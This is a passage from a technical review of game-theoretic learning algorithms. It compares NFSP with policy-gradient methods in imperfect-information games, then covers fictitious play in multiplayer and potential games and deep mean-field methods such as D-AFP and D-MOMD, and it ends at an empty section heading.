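(The formula given with their software adds the two players' gains without halving them, so these figures may be twice what the halved definition would give. In ordinary dark hex, every method was practically at equilibrium.)

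If fictitious play converged at Karlin's rate in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, it would need about 160,000 iterations to match what CFR achieved in 512, or about 300 times as many. NFSP approximates fictitious play, so it cannot be expected to reach a good policy quickly when fictitious play is slow.

Replacing the exact calculations with learning has a second drawback. Each best response requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, and the average needs many of these responses. NFSP saves time by never solving any of these problems completely. It updates both networks while play continues, so the average includes many partly learned responses.

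The average policy also gets little data. With η at its default of 0.1, only one game in ten adds to its memory. Ten million steps therefore supply about a million examples, divided between two players, for games with 6 to 27 million information states. A policy-gradient method uses all 10 million steps to train the policy it will eventually play. This should matter less in longer runs, but it is a serious handicap in short ones.

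Regularisation (penalties like MMD's) can't fully explain the ranking, because R-NaD is regularised too and usually trailed PPO. In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) suspect that the cause is R-NaD's policy update rule, which researchers have studied much less than ordinary policy gradients. If so, decades of practical improvements to policy gradients also account for some of the lead that policy-gradient methods have over NFSP.

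### How far to trust the comparison

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the matter. Four of their five games are variations on two board games. They tested only the original NFSP, although these methods have many later variants. They also stopped training at 10 million steps, when preliminary experiments suggested that every method was still improving, so methods that started slowly could catch up with more training.

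Their choice of settings may also have put NFSP at a disadvantage. The policy-gradient methods started from a bonus for randomness of 0.05, a value that had already worked for MMD in games of this kind. NFSP's defaults came from an example for Leduc hold'em, a game tens of thousands of times smaller. Its learning rates started at 0.01, and the search went no lower than 0.00125, which is five times PPO's default. Heinrich and Silver had used plain gradient descent, but Rudolph and colleagues trained every method with Adam, which generally needs lower learning rates. They acknowledge that good settings for NFSP may lie outside the range they searched.

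The NFSP code also trained separate networks for the two players, while each policy-gradient method trained one network for both. A shared network trains on twice as much play and can apply what it learns about the board from one side to the other. This difference would favour the policy-gradient methods even if the algorithms were equally good.

Their own results show how much settings can matter. The best bonuses for randomness were between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Earlier researchers who used such defaults would have found that PPO performed badly in games with hidden information, and may have blamed the method. Bad settings could likewise explain part of NFSP's poor results, though a search over 50 settings makes it unlikely that they explain everything.

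### Improving the policy gradients

More recent work has mostly tried to remove the remaining weaknesses of regularised self-play, one of which is bias. Suppose one action is worth 1.0 and another 0.9, α is 0.1, and the reference policy is an even mix. If the values stay fixed, MMD settles on the Boltzmann rule that MF-Q uses, with α as the temperature, and takes the better action only 73 percent of the time. In a game, the players settle on a softened equilibrium, and Holeček and Lisý (2026) point out in *NashDreamer* that this always leaves some exploitability.

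Yu and colleagues deal with this by making the policy the new reference once it has settled, then continuing to learn from there. In the example, the better action's share rises from 50 to 73 percent in the first round, then to 88 and 95 percent in the next two. They prove that a version with exact calculations reaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The practical version, NashPG, uses neural networks and has no such guarantee. In Leduc, dark hex and phantom tic-tac-toe, its exploitability was as low as or lower than that of earlier methods that learn from play alone.

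A second weakness is noise, which *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) traces to generalised advantage estimation (GAE), PPO's usual method for judging whether an action did better than expected. In matching pennies at equilibrium, heads is worth exactly 0 to player 1. But player 2's coin is random, so GAE can give +1 after one game and −1 after the next, even if the program's value estimates are perfect. This noise tends to fade in single-agent problems as the policy becomes more decisive, but it persists in poker because good play remains random.

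The VRPO method trains a network to estimate the value of each action and averages over the actions that a player might take later. In the example, it averages +1 and −1, which gives the correct value, 0. MF-Q's update averages over actions in a similar way.

Fan and Farina tested VRPO on liar's dice and the two abrupt board games. Its exact exploitability was more than 15 percent lower than that of tuned PPO, PPG and MMD, and it used about 5 percent more compute. The tuned baselines also did better than the results that Rudolph and colleagues reported. Longer training may explain part of that improvement. Fan and Farina trained on about 4 million games per run, which is at least 20 million steps on the board games, where each game takes at least five moves. They did not include NFSP as a baseline.

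Fan and Farina also trained VRPO on no-limit Texas hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets. Without searching ahead during play, it won 33 ± 19 mbb per hand over a million hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program. They don't regard this as a decisive win. Like Heinrich and Silver's evidence in limit hold'em, the result comes from play against a particular opponent and doesn't measure exploitability.

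The third weakness is that policy gradients need a lot of play. NashDreamer learns a model of the game and trains the players on simulated games inside it. Holeček and Lisý argue that the model must be given both players' actions, because a model given only one player's actions can't separate the rules of the game from the opponent's habits. This is the same moving-target problem that independent learners face. They demonstrated it in a version of rock-paper-scissors that doubled the payoffs whenever someone played paper. The model given both actions learned the payoffs perfectly, while the error of the model given one action grew during training.

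Across five benchmark games, NashDreamer learned faster early in training than the same methods did without a model. Holeček and Lisý say that well-tuned policy gradients reach excellent policies when games are easy to generate, and they don't present NashDreamer as a replacement for them. In 2016, NFSP was meant to improve on methods of that kind.

### Where NFSP stands now

NFSP is now mainly a baseline in two-player games. Deep CFR is stronger where a program can return to a position and try every action, and policy gradients have usually been stronger where it can only play games through. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, still includes NFSP among the methods tested on small stochastic games and two-player video games. Researchers have also applied NFSP to network security, radar jamming and air combat, though Rudolph and colleagues suggest that simpler policy-gradient methods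 might do better in applications like these.

NFSP's newer variants are harder to judge. Rudolph and colleagues list four from 2019 to 2023. Three have exact exploitability figures, but only for Kuhn poker or Leduc hold'em, and the fourth has only approximate figures or match results. The 2026 versions in *BluffJAX* were also tested only on those two small games. They replace NFSP's outdated Q-learning, but they still have to learn an average policy from a small share of the play. A fair test on the five larger games would train them for longer than 10 million steps, search lower learning rates and use one network for both players. The software to measure the result is public.

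## Games with more than two players

All the NFSP results so far come from two-player zero-sum games, but the algorithm doesn't require two players. Heinrich and Silver wrote it with one agent for each player, and each agent trains against all the others at once. However, fictitious play, which NFSP builds on, can fail when the players' interests are not exactly opposed, even if there are only two players.

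### Shapley's game

In 1964 Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, gave the standard example. Each cell shows player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. Player 1 earns 1 for choosing the same number as player 2. Player 2 earns 1 for choosing the number just below player 1's, with 3 counting as just below 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose all three numbers equally often, and each earns 1/3 per round on average.

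Suppose both start with action 1, and a player whose best responses are tied repeats its last action. Fictitious play then goes as follows.

| Rounds | Actions (row, column) | Length of run | Player 1's counts so far | Player 2's counts so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2–3 | 1, 3 | 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 2 |
| 4–7 | 3, 3 | 4 | 3, 0, 4 | 1, 0, 6 |
| 8–14 | 3, 2 | 7 | 3, 0, 11 | 1, 7, 6 |
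| 15–26 | 2, 2 | 12 | 3, 12, 11 | 1, 19, 6 |
| 27–45 | 2, 1 | 19 | 3, 31, 11 | 20, 19, 6 |
| 46–74 | 1, 1 | 29 | 32, 31, 11 | 49, 19, 6 |
| 75–118 | 1, 3 | 44 | 76, 31, 11 | 49, 19, 50 |

Each run lasts until a player has chosen a new action more often than an old one. After round 45, player 1 has chosen row 2 in 31 rounds and row 1 in only 3, so player 2 keeps playing column 1 until player 1 has chosen row 1 another 29 times. Shapley calculated that each run is eventually 1.466 times as long as the one before, so each cycle of six runs is about ten times as long as the previous cycle.

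In matching pennies, each run was only four rounds longer than the last, so each new run made up a smaller share of the history. In Shapley's game, the latest run always makes up about a third of all rounds, so the average keeps shifting toward it. After 45 rounds, player 1 has chosen row 2 in 69 percent of them. After 118 rounds, the most common choice is row 1, at 64 percent, and after 282 it is row 3, at 62 percent. After 641 rounds, player 2 could still gain 0.23 per round by switching to a best response to player 1's average.

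Fictitious play sometimes converges if it starts from a different point. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, tried 100,000 random starts on a version of Shapley's game with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, and 33,403 of them converged. About a third succeeded probably because three of the nine cells pay both players 0. If the players' first best responses put them in one of these cells, they keep returning to these cells and move through the three actions in step, which evens out their averages.

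The players do better on the cycle than they would at equilibrium. In every round, one player or the other earns 1, so together they earn 1 per round instead of the equilibrium's 2/3. Each player's share swings between about 40 and 60 percent, which is always more than the 1/3 each would earn at equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, treat such cycles as outcomes worth predicting. They prove that if no player can gain by leaving a cycle, play that starts near the cycle stays near it, and they give an efficient test for whether a given cycle is stable.

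### Potential games

Fictitious play does converge in potential games, with any number of players. A potential game has a single function Φ that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. The Gaussian Squeeze is a potential game because all agents share one reward, which serves as Φ. The Ising game is another, and its Φ adds up the matches between neighbours. Shapley's game can't have such a function because each of the six switches in its cycle raises the switching player's payoff by 1, so Φ would have to rise six times and still return to its starting value.

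Monderer and Shapley proved the convergence result in 1996. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023) write in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* that it holds for any starting point and any tie-breaking rule, but doesn't limit how long convergence takes. They then construct two-player games with a shared payoff in which it takes extremely long. Their six-action example is below, with the payoff to both players in each cell.

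| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both players want to reach the payoff of 11. If they start in the bottom left corner, they have to climb through payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and so on, with one player switching actions at a time. Because each switch raises the payoff by only 1, the new action takes a long time to make up for the old action's whole accumulated score. The players stay at the first six payoffs for 1, 2, 7, 28, 141 and 846 rounds, and at the tenth for more than four million. Although the game has only 36 cells, they first reach the 11 after about 4.7 million rounds.

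Exploitability would hardly show the problem. After 480,789 rounds, the players still have not tried row 3, yet neither could gain more than about 0.12 by switching alone from its average policy. Their average policies earn about 8.75 each.

Fictitious play can become much slower with more players. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) prove in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* that with n players and only two actions each, it can need a number of rounds that grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, up to a constant in the exponent. If that constant were 1, ten players could need more than 10³⁰⁰ rounds.

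These are worst cases, and ordinary potential games can be easy. Ganzfried (2020) generated 1,000 five-player congestion games, a type of potential game in which players compete for shared facilities, in *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization*. After 10,000 rounds of fictitious play, the most any player could gain by switching strategies averaged 0.000024, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

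*Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) shows that plain regret matching, the rule behind CFR, can also take exponentially long in a two-player game with a shared payoff. A variant that resets negative regrets to zero after every round gets within ε of an equilibrium in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε⁴. The reset helps because plain regret matching can stall until a good action's negative regret recovers.

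### What a third player changes

Three-player poker is zero-sum because winnings and losses cancel, but the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games do not apply to it. Adding a third player who makes no choices, and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total, turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. Finding an equilibrium in three-player zero-sum games is therefore at least as hard as in general two-player games, for which no efficient algorithm is known.

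With three players, as with the armies in Battle, low exploitability also doesn't rule out losses when several others change together. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. When all three choose at random, everyone earns 0 on average and nobody can gain by switching alone, so this is an exact Nash equilibrium. If players 1 and 2 both switch to always showing heads, player 3 differs from them half the time under its equilibrium policy and loses 1 per round on average. In a two-player zero-sum game, its equilibrium policy would have protected it.

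Equilibria are also no longer interchangeable. "Everyone shows heads" and "everyone shows tails" are both equilibria of this game, but a player who learned the first loses 2 every round against two players who learned the second. A multiplayer policy that did well in self-play can therefore fail against policies from another training run of the same algorithm.

Averaging each opponent's play separately can also hide correlation between opponents. Suppose players 1 and 2 have always matched, showing heads together half the time and tails together the other half, and player 3 can also sit out for a fee of 0.5. If player 3 averages each opponent separately, it treats them as two independent fair coins and expects to earn 0 by playing. It therefore plays, and loses 1 per round if they keep matching. If it used the joint record instead, it would detect the matching and pay the fee. *A survey of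 random processes with reinforcement* calls separate averages overly naive because the players have seen the joint record.

NFSP in effect averages each player's play separately. Each average-policy network chooses its actions without knowing what the others will choose, so any correlation between players' actions that isn't based on shared information disappears. Regret matching has a guarantee for any number of players, but it applies to the joint record of play, which approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player would have gained by playing one fixed action throughout while the others' choices stayed the same. Splitting the joint record into one average policy per player loses that guarantee.

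Cycling also occurs with three players, and it needs fewer actions per player than with two. In James Jordan's 1993 game, each player has two actions. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. From three heads, player 3 switches to tails, then player 2 follows, then player 1. Player 3 then switches back, and the other two follow in the same order. Biggar and Papadimitriou's theorem covers this cycle of six outcomes. Two of the three players get what they want in every outcome on the cycle, compared with an average of one and a half at the equilibrium, where everyone chooses at random.

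### What each extra player costs NFSP

Each NFSP agent has two memories and three networks, including a slowly updated copy that supplies training targets. The totals below are for one agent per player, with the memory sizes that Heinrich and Silver used for Leduc hold'em.

| Players | Networks, including copies | Memories | Stored entries | Chance that all opponents use their average policies in a given game |
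|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4.4 million | 90% |
| 6 | 18 | 12 | 13.2 million | 59% |
| 100 | 300 | 200 | 220 million | 0.003% |

Storage grows only in proportion to the number of players, which is manageable for a poker table. The last column assumes that each agent plays its best response in a tenth of its games. In a typical game with 100 players, each agent therefore trains against about ten opponents that are trying out their newest policy.

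The networks also need more inputs. In two-player limit hold'em, 80 of the 288 inputs describe the betting. Heinrich and Silver could leave out folds because a two-player hand ends when someone folds. With six players, the betting history would need 6 players × 4 rounds × 5 raise levels × 3 actions = 360 inputs, for a total of 568.

Tabular fictitious play scales much worse than NFSP. *Empirical Centroid Fictitious Play* (2013) lists communication, memory and computation as obstacles to using the tabular method in large games. With 100 players and two actions each, computing an exact best response requires averaging over 2⁹⁹ combinations of the others' actions, unless the game has structure that simplifies the sum. NFSP learns from sampled games, so it never computes this average.

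All the players could also share one network, so there would be only one to train, as with a single agent, and it would learn from everyone's experience. This assumes that the players are interchangeable, with the same actions and the same payoffs from the same position. It also makes them all play the same policy unless the network receives each player's identity as an input. In the Gaussian Squeeze with 1,000 agents, for example, such a policy can't assign 445 of them to pick 1 and the rest to pick 0. It can only make each agent pick 1 with probability 0.445. The resulting random variation in the total would reduce the reward by less than 1 percent, but the loss would be larger in a game where exactly one agent must act.

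### Four police officers, one learner

Designers can also reduce the number of players by merging some of them. *Solving Large-Scale Extensive-Form Network Security Games via Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats four police officers as a single defender chasing an attacker on a road network. The attacker starts near the centre and tries to reach an exit within T steps. The defender can see where the attacker is, while the attacker knows only where the officers started. The defender earns 1 if the attacker fails.

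Five pieces move on the map, but only two players learn. One program, the defender, moves all four officers. Only the defender uses neural networks. The attacker chooses among whole routes or destinations and keeps a running average of how well each has worked. The experiment therefore tests NFSP with a huge number of actions, not with many players.

With 100 junctions, four officers have 100⁴, or 100 million, possible joint positions, and a standard NFSP network would need an output for each. Xue and colleagues' networks take a legal joint move as input and return its score, so they need to score only the currently legal moves. If each officer can move to four neighbouring junctions, there are 256 of these. Ten officers would have more than a million, so the method doesn't scale well with team size.

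Xue and colleagues tested the trained defender against a new attacker, which learned with a deep Q-network for 200,000 games. The table shows how often the defender won.

| Map | Time limit (steps) | NFSP variant | Random defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grid | 70 | 17.7% | 7.3% |
| Artificial grid | 90 | 12.1% | 7.2% |
| Artificial grid | 300 | 8.3% | 6.8% |
| Singapore's main roads | 30 | 12.3% | 2.3% |
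| Singapore's main roads | 300 | 7.2% | 0.6% |

The NFSP variant always performed better, though the margins of error overlap on the grid with 300 steps. An earlier exact method ran out of memory on all five games. The percentages are upper estimates, since a better attacker might have won more often. Nobody knows the best possible result, so a win rate of 8 percent could be close to optimal or far from it.

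Merging the officers is safe because they share a payoff and all their information. Merging teammates who cannot see each other's cards, as in bridge, would change the game.

### Random games and three-player poker

The most systematic evidence on players that learn separately comes from tabular methods. Ganzfried's 2020 study also ran fictitious play and regret matching on thousands of one-move games with random payoffs between 0 and 1. The table gives the results for ten actions per player. The error is the most that any player could gain by switching strategy alone, and the last column gives the calculated error if everyone chose at random.

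| Players | Fictitious play | Regret matching | Everyone random (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, zero-sum | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.17 |
| 2, unrelated payoffs | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.060 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.064 | 0.006 |

Ganzfried concluded that fictitious play beats regret matching with three or more players, the reverse of the two-player zero-sum result. This is less impressive when the methods are compared with random choice. Both are far better than random choice with two players, about equal to it with three, and worse with four or five. When four opponents randomise over ten actions each, a player's payoff from any action is an average over 10,000 random numbers, so all its actions are worth nearly the same and nobody gains much by switching. Fictitious play started from this random mixture and moved away from it. The five-player runs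 lasted only 1,000 rounds, a tenth as long as the others. *Fictitious Play with Maximin Initialization* (2022) reports that running fictitious play from several starting points and keeping the best result reduces the error, in some cases by a factor of ten.

Real games have more structure than random ones, and self-play has done better in poker than the theory suggests. In three-player Leduc hold'em, earlier researchers ran tabular CFR for 100 million iterations, and a player could still gain 0.130 by switching strategies. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) repeated the test with 30 runs of only 10,000 iterations, and no player could gain more than 0.017 in any run. For comparison, NFSP's result in the two-player game allowed a gain of up to 0.12.

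The same paper also measured vulnerability, which is how much a player can lose when the others change their strategies. The paper looks for games that are close to a sum of two-player contests, one for each pair of players, because self-play is safer in them. MF-Q's derivation assumes a similar pairwise form. The heads-or-tails game above doesn't have this form, since a player benefits from differing from one opponent but not from differing from both, which is bad for that player.

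Programs have also played well in larger poker games without any guarantee. In 2019, a program that combined CFR with search during play reached superhuman strength in multiplayer poker. This is evidence of how well it played against humans, but it doesn't establish how close the program was to an equilibrium.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced PSRO, used NFSP as a baseline in three-player Leduc. It tuned NFSP for three goals, and the best learning rate for the best-response network was different each time. The rate was 0.0001 for minimising the players' total gain from switching strategies, 0.001 for maximising winnings against random opponents, and 0.00001 for maximising winnings against opponents trained with CFR. The setting that came closest to equilibrium was therefore not the one that won the most against either kind of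 opponent. The lowest total gain also came with an anticipatory parameter of 0.5, the value at which learning had levelled off in Heinrich and Silver's two-player tests, so settings tuned for two players may not carry over to three.

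## Fictitious play against a whole population

A game with 100 players would take 300 networks if each player had its own NFSP agent, and every agent would face 99 opponents that were still learning. Mean-field games avoid both problems by assuming infinitely many identical agents. A single agent then has no effect on the population, so it is enough to train one typical agent against the distribution of the others. Two groups introduced these games independently in the mid-2000s: Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines. Researchers have since adapted fictitious play to them, first with tables and later with neural networks.

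### A beach with two spots

Perrin, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games*, use the example of a beach where people want to be near the bar but away from the crowd. A version with only two spots is small enough to solve by hand. Each person picks a spot once and earns

next to the bar: 1 − ln(share of people there)

at the far end: −ln(share of people there)

If half the population is at each spot, the reward is 1.69 at the bar and 0.69 at the far end, so a typical agent's best response is to go to the bar. But if everyone adopts that policy, everyone ends up at the bar, where the reward falls to 1. The far end is then empty, and an agent who went there alone would get an unlimited reward, so the policy is not a best response to the distribution it produces.

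An equilibrium is a policy for which the two agree. Here each agent goes to the bar with probability 0.731, so 73.1 percent of the population is there. Both spots then give a reward of 1.31, and no agent gains by switching.

Exploitability in a mean-field game is what one agent could gain by switching to a best response while the population keeps its policy. With half the population at each spot, an agent earns 1.19 on average and could earn 1.69 by always going to the bar, so the exploitability is 0.5. Perrin and colleagues do not halve or scale this number. They warn that its absolute size means little because it grows with the rewards, which vary between games.

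In a longer game, agents move from state to state, and the population's distribution changes at every step. If μₙ(x) is the share of agents in state x at step n, then

μₙ₊₁(x′) = Σ μₙ(x) πₙ(a | x) p(x′ | x, a, μₙ)

where πₙ is the policy at step n, p gives the chances of moving, and the sum runs over all states x and actions a. Starting from a known distribution, this formula gives the whole future of the population under a policy.

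An MF-Q agent has to observe its neighbours' mean action before it can act. In a mean-field game, individual randomness averages out across infinitely many agents, so the population's distribution at each step is predictable. An agent that knows the time and its own state therefore does not need to observe the population.

### Fictitious play and monotonicity

The simplest way to look for an equilibrium is to compute a best response, work out the distribution it produces, compute a best response to that distribution, and repeat. On the two-spot beach, this never converges. The table shows the share of the population at the bar under this method and two others.

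| Round | Best response to the latest distribution | Fictitious play | Mirror descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 62.2% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 67.9% |
| 3 | 100% | 62.5% | 70.6% |
| 4 | 0% | 70% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 75% | 72.5% |
| 9 | 100% | 75% | 73.1% |

In fictitious play, the typical agent plays a best response to the average of all the distributions so far. The average keeps crossing the equilibrium share, but each new best response has less weight in the average than the one before, so the swings shrink.

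In a game with several steps, the average policy at each state weights each past policy by the share of the population that reached the state under that policy. This share corresponds to the reach probability in poker.

Perrin and colleagues prove convergence for games that meet the Lasry–Lions monotonicity condition. The part of the reward that depends on the population, r(x, μ), must satisfy

Σ ( μ(x) − μ′(x) ) · ( r(x, μ) − r(x, μ′) ) ≤ 0

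for any two distributions μ and μ′, with the sum running over states. Roughly, agents prefer uncrowded states. If the share at the bar rises from 50 to 75 percent, the reward there falls by 0.41, while the reward at the far end rises by 0.69 as its share falls by 25 points. The sum is −0.25 × 0.41 − 0.25 × 0.69, or about −0.27, so the condition holds for this pair. The Ising game is the opposite case, since its agents like company, and it has more than one equilibrium.

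The theorem guarantees that exploitability shrinks at least as fast as 1/t in a version of fictitious play where the average changes continuously. For the ordinary version, which moves in steps, Perrin and colleagues only conjecture a rate of 1/√t. In their experiments, exploitability fell at a rate close to 1/t with exact best responses, and more slowly when the best responses were learned by Q-learning.

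One of those experiments used a linear-quadratic game, in which agents on a line lose reward in proportion to their squared distance from the population's average position, m. Putting that reward into the sum gives a positive multiple of (m − m′)², so the game is not monotone. Fictitious play still gathered two separate groups into one, as it should, and its exploitability fell at about the usual rate, so monotonicity, though enough for convergence, is not always necessary.

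### Mirror descent with hundreds of billions of states

*Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Laurière and colleagues, 2024) describes two drawbacks of fictitious play. Every round requires a full best response, and the steps keep shrinking, so progress becomes very slow after even a moderate number of rounds.

Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent*, avoid both. Each round of mirror descent has four steps:

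1. Compute the distribution that the current policy produces.
2. Compute the Q-values of the current policy against that distribution. This takes less work than finding a best response.
3. Add these Q-values to a running total for each state and action.
4. Choose each action with probability proportional to exp(total / τ), where τ is a constant that sets the step size.

The last column of the table above uses τ = 2. At 50 percent, the bar is worth 1 more than the far end, so the totals differ by 1. Dividing by τ gives odds of e^0.5 to 1, or a 62.2 percent share for the bar. At that share the bar is worth only 0.5 more, so the next round adds half as much to the exponent. Each round halves the remaining gap in value, while in fictitious play the swings shrink only like 1/t.

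The step size matters, though. With τ = 1, mirror descent would reach this small game's equilibrium in one round, but with τ below 0.5 its swings would keep growing. Perolat and colleagues needed much smaller steps in long games, where Q-values sum rewards over thousands of moves.

A continuous version of mirror descent has been proved to converge in strictly monotone games, but the proof gives no rate. In experiments, mirror descent was consistently faster than fictitious play. One experiment simulated the evacuation of a building with 20 floors, each 200 by 200 squares, over 10,000 steps.

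Their largest game has a crowd following a target on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid. Every 200 steps the target jumps towards one of the four corners, and it does so five times. The solution needs a separate entry for each position, each step and each possible history of jumps, which makes

10⁶ × 200 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024) = 2.73 × 10¹¹ states

and more than a trillion pairs of states and actions. Mirror descent needed 5 terabytes of memory. Fictitious play would have needed 10, since it has to store the latest best response as well as the average, and Perolat and colleagues compared the two methods only on smaller versions of this game.

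Tables can be practical in a mean-field game, however large the population, because they only have to cover one typical agent's states. But every entry still takes up memory, and the calculations also require the exact rules of the game.

### Why networks are hard to average

Neural networks could remove both limits, but fictitious play has to average policies and mirror descent has to add up Q-values. A tabular method can do this entry by entry, but averaging the weights of neural networks does not average their outputs.

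A small network multiplies its input by a weight u, replaces a negative result with 0, and multiplies by a second weight v. Network A has u = 1 and v = 1, and network B has u = −1 and v = −1. For an input of 2, A outputs 2 and B outputs 0, so the average output is 1. Averaging the weights instead gives a network with u = 0 and v = 0, which outputs 0 for every input.

The safe alternative is to keep all the networks. An agent can then play the average policy by picking one past best response at random before each game, as in ordinary fictitious play. After 1,000 rounds this requires storing 1,000 networks, and harder games need more rounds as well as larger networks. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games*, developed two ways to avoid storing every network, one for fictitious play and one for mirror descent.

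### Deep Average-network Fictitious Play

The first method, D-AFP, borrows the average-policy network from NFSP. Each round works as follows:

1. Compute the distribution that the average-policy network produces, step by step from the starting distribution.
2. Hold this distribution fixed and train a best-response network against it with deep Q-learning.
3. Play games with the new best response and add its states and actions to a memory that also holds examples from earlier rounds.
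4. Train the average-policy network to imitate the examples in the memory.

The memory weights the policies correctly for the same reason as in poker.

NFSP updates both of its networks continually while its opponents are learning too. D-AFP holds the population still while it trains each best response, which removes the moving-target problem within a round and leaves deep Q-learning with an ordinary single-agent problem. It also doesn't need NFSP's anticipatory parameter, because it collects examples of the best response in separate games that don't affect the population. Its drawback, as Laurière and colleagues point out, is that the memory of examples grows with every round. A fixed-size memory like NFSP's would avoid this but would hold fewer and fewer examples of each old best response.

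### Deep Munchausen Online Mirror Descent

The second method, D-MOMD, needs neither an average-policy network nor a memory of old rounds. It relies on the fact that the latest policy already contains the running total. Mirror descent's policy is proportional to exp(total / τ), and adding the new Q-values to the total multiplies the old policy by exp(Q / τ):

new policy ∝ old policy × exp(Q / τ) = exp( (Q + τ ln(old policy)) / τ )

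A single network can therefore learn the modified value Q̃ = Q + τ ln(old policy), so there is no need to add up networks. The trick comes from Munchausen reinforcement learning, a single-agent method.

On the two-spot beach with τ = 2, the first policy is an even split, so the modified values add 2 ln(0.5) = −1.39 to the true values. This gives 1.69 − 1.39 = 0.31 for the bar and 0.69 − 1.39 = −0.69 for the far end. They differ by 1, so the policy moves to 62.2 percent at the bar. In the next round, the true values differ by only 0.5, but the logarithms of 0.622 and 0.378 also differ by 0.5, which adds 1 after multiplying by τ. The modified values therefore differ by 1.5, the sum of the true differences in the two rounds. The network recovers this sum without having stored the first round's values.

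In a game with several steps, the network learns Q̃ by deep Q-learning with a changed target:

r + α τ ln π(a | x) + Σ π(a′ | x′) [ Q̃(x′, a′) − τ ln π(a′ | x′) ]

Here π is the previous round's policy, x′ is the next state, and the sum runs over the actions a′ available in x′. The first logarithm adds the term that carries information from earlier rounds. The second subtracts that term at the next state, where it would otherwise count as a reward.

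With α = 1, Laurière and colleagues prove that the method is equivalent to mirror descent when the calculations are exact. This version can be numerically unstable because the probability of a bad action goes to zero, so its logarithm goes to minus infinity and the network has to represent ever larger negative numbers. Setting α a little below 1 prevents this but has the same effect as rewarding agents for acting randomly. In the beach example, with τ = 2 and α = 0.9, the share of agents at the bar settles at 69.7 percent instead of 73.1, and an agent could then gain 0.05 by switching.

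### Five test games

Laurière and colleagues tested the two methods on five games. The last column of the table gives the number of states times the number of steps.

| Game | What agents want | States | Steps | States × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | to avoid infection without staying at home too much | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Linear-quadratic | to stay near the population's average position | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
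| Four rooms | to avoid crowds | 100 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Maze | to reach a target, with crowds making movement costly | 400 | 100 | 40,000 |
| Chasing | to catch one rival population and avoid another | 75 | 10 | 750 |

The three baselines were also deep learning methods. One computes a best response to the latest distribution, as in the second column of the beach table. Policy iteration finds the Q-values of the current policy and switches to the actions with the highest values. Boltzmann iteration applies the Boltzmann rule to the Q-values of a best response. It discards earlier rounds, so it needs a high temperature to be stable. In the beach example, with an even split as its reference policy, it settles only at temperatures above 1, where it puts at most 62 percent of the population at the bar.

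D-MOMD reached the lowest exploitability in all five games. Laurière and colleagues report that D-AFP also beat the baselines in every game except the maze, where they say only that D-MOMD beat the other methods. In the epidemic game, exploitability fell steadily with D-AFP and D-MOMD, but not with any of the baselines. The paper presents the results as curves, without a table of final values, and each curve shows a method's best result from a search over settings.

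These results are strong against the baselines, but they don't show that networks can replace tables in larger games. The maze has about 40,000 combinations of state and step, which a table could easily store. Perolat and colleagues' tabular game was almost seven million times larger. In the linear-quadratic game, Laurière and colleagues ran tabular mirror descent as a benchmark, and it reached an exploitability of 10⁻¹². They did find that the four-room game needs a network with at least one hidden layer, because a linear function could not represent a good policy.

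The methods also still depend on knowing the rules of the game. The best-response and Q-value networks learn from sampled moves, but Laurière and colleagues computed the population's distribution exactly, using the true probabilities of moving between states, to isolate the errors from deep learning. Without known rules, a program would have to estimate the distribution by simulating many agents, which would add another source of error.

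### When the whole population shares a shock

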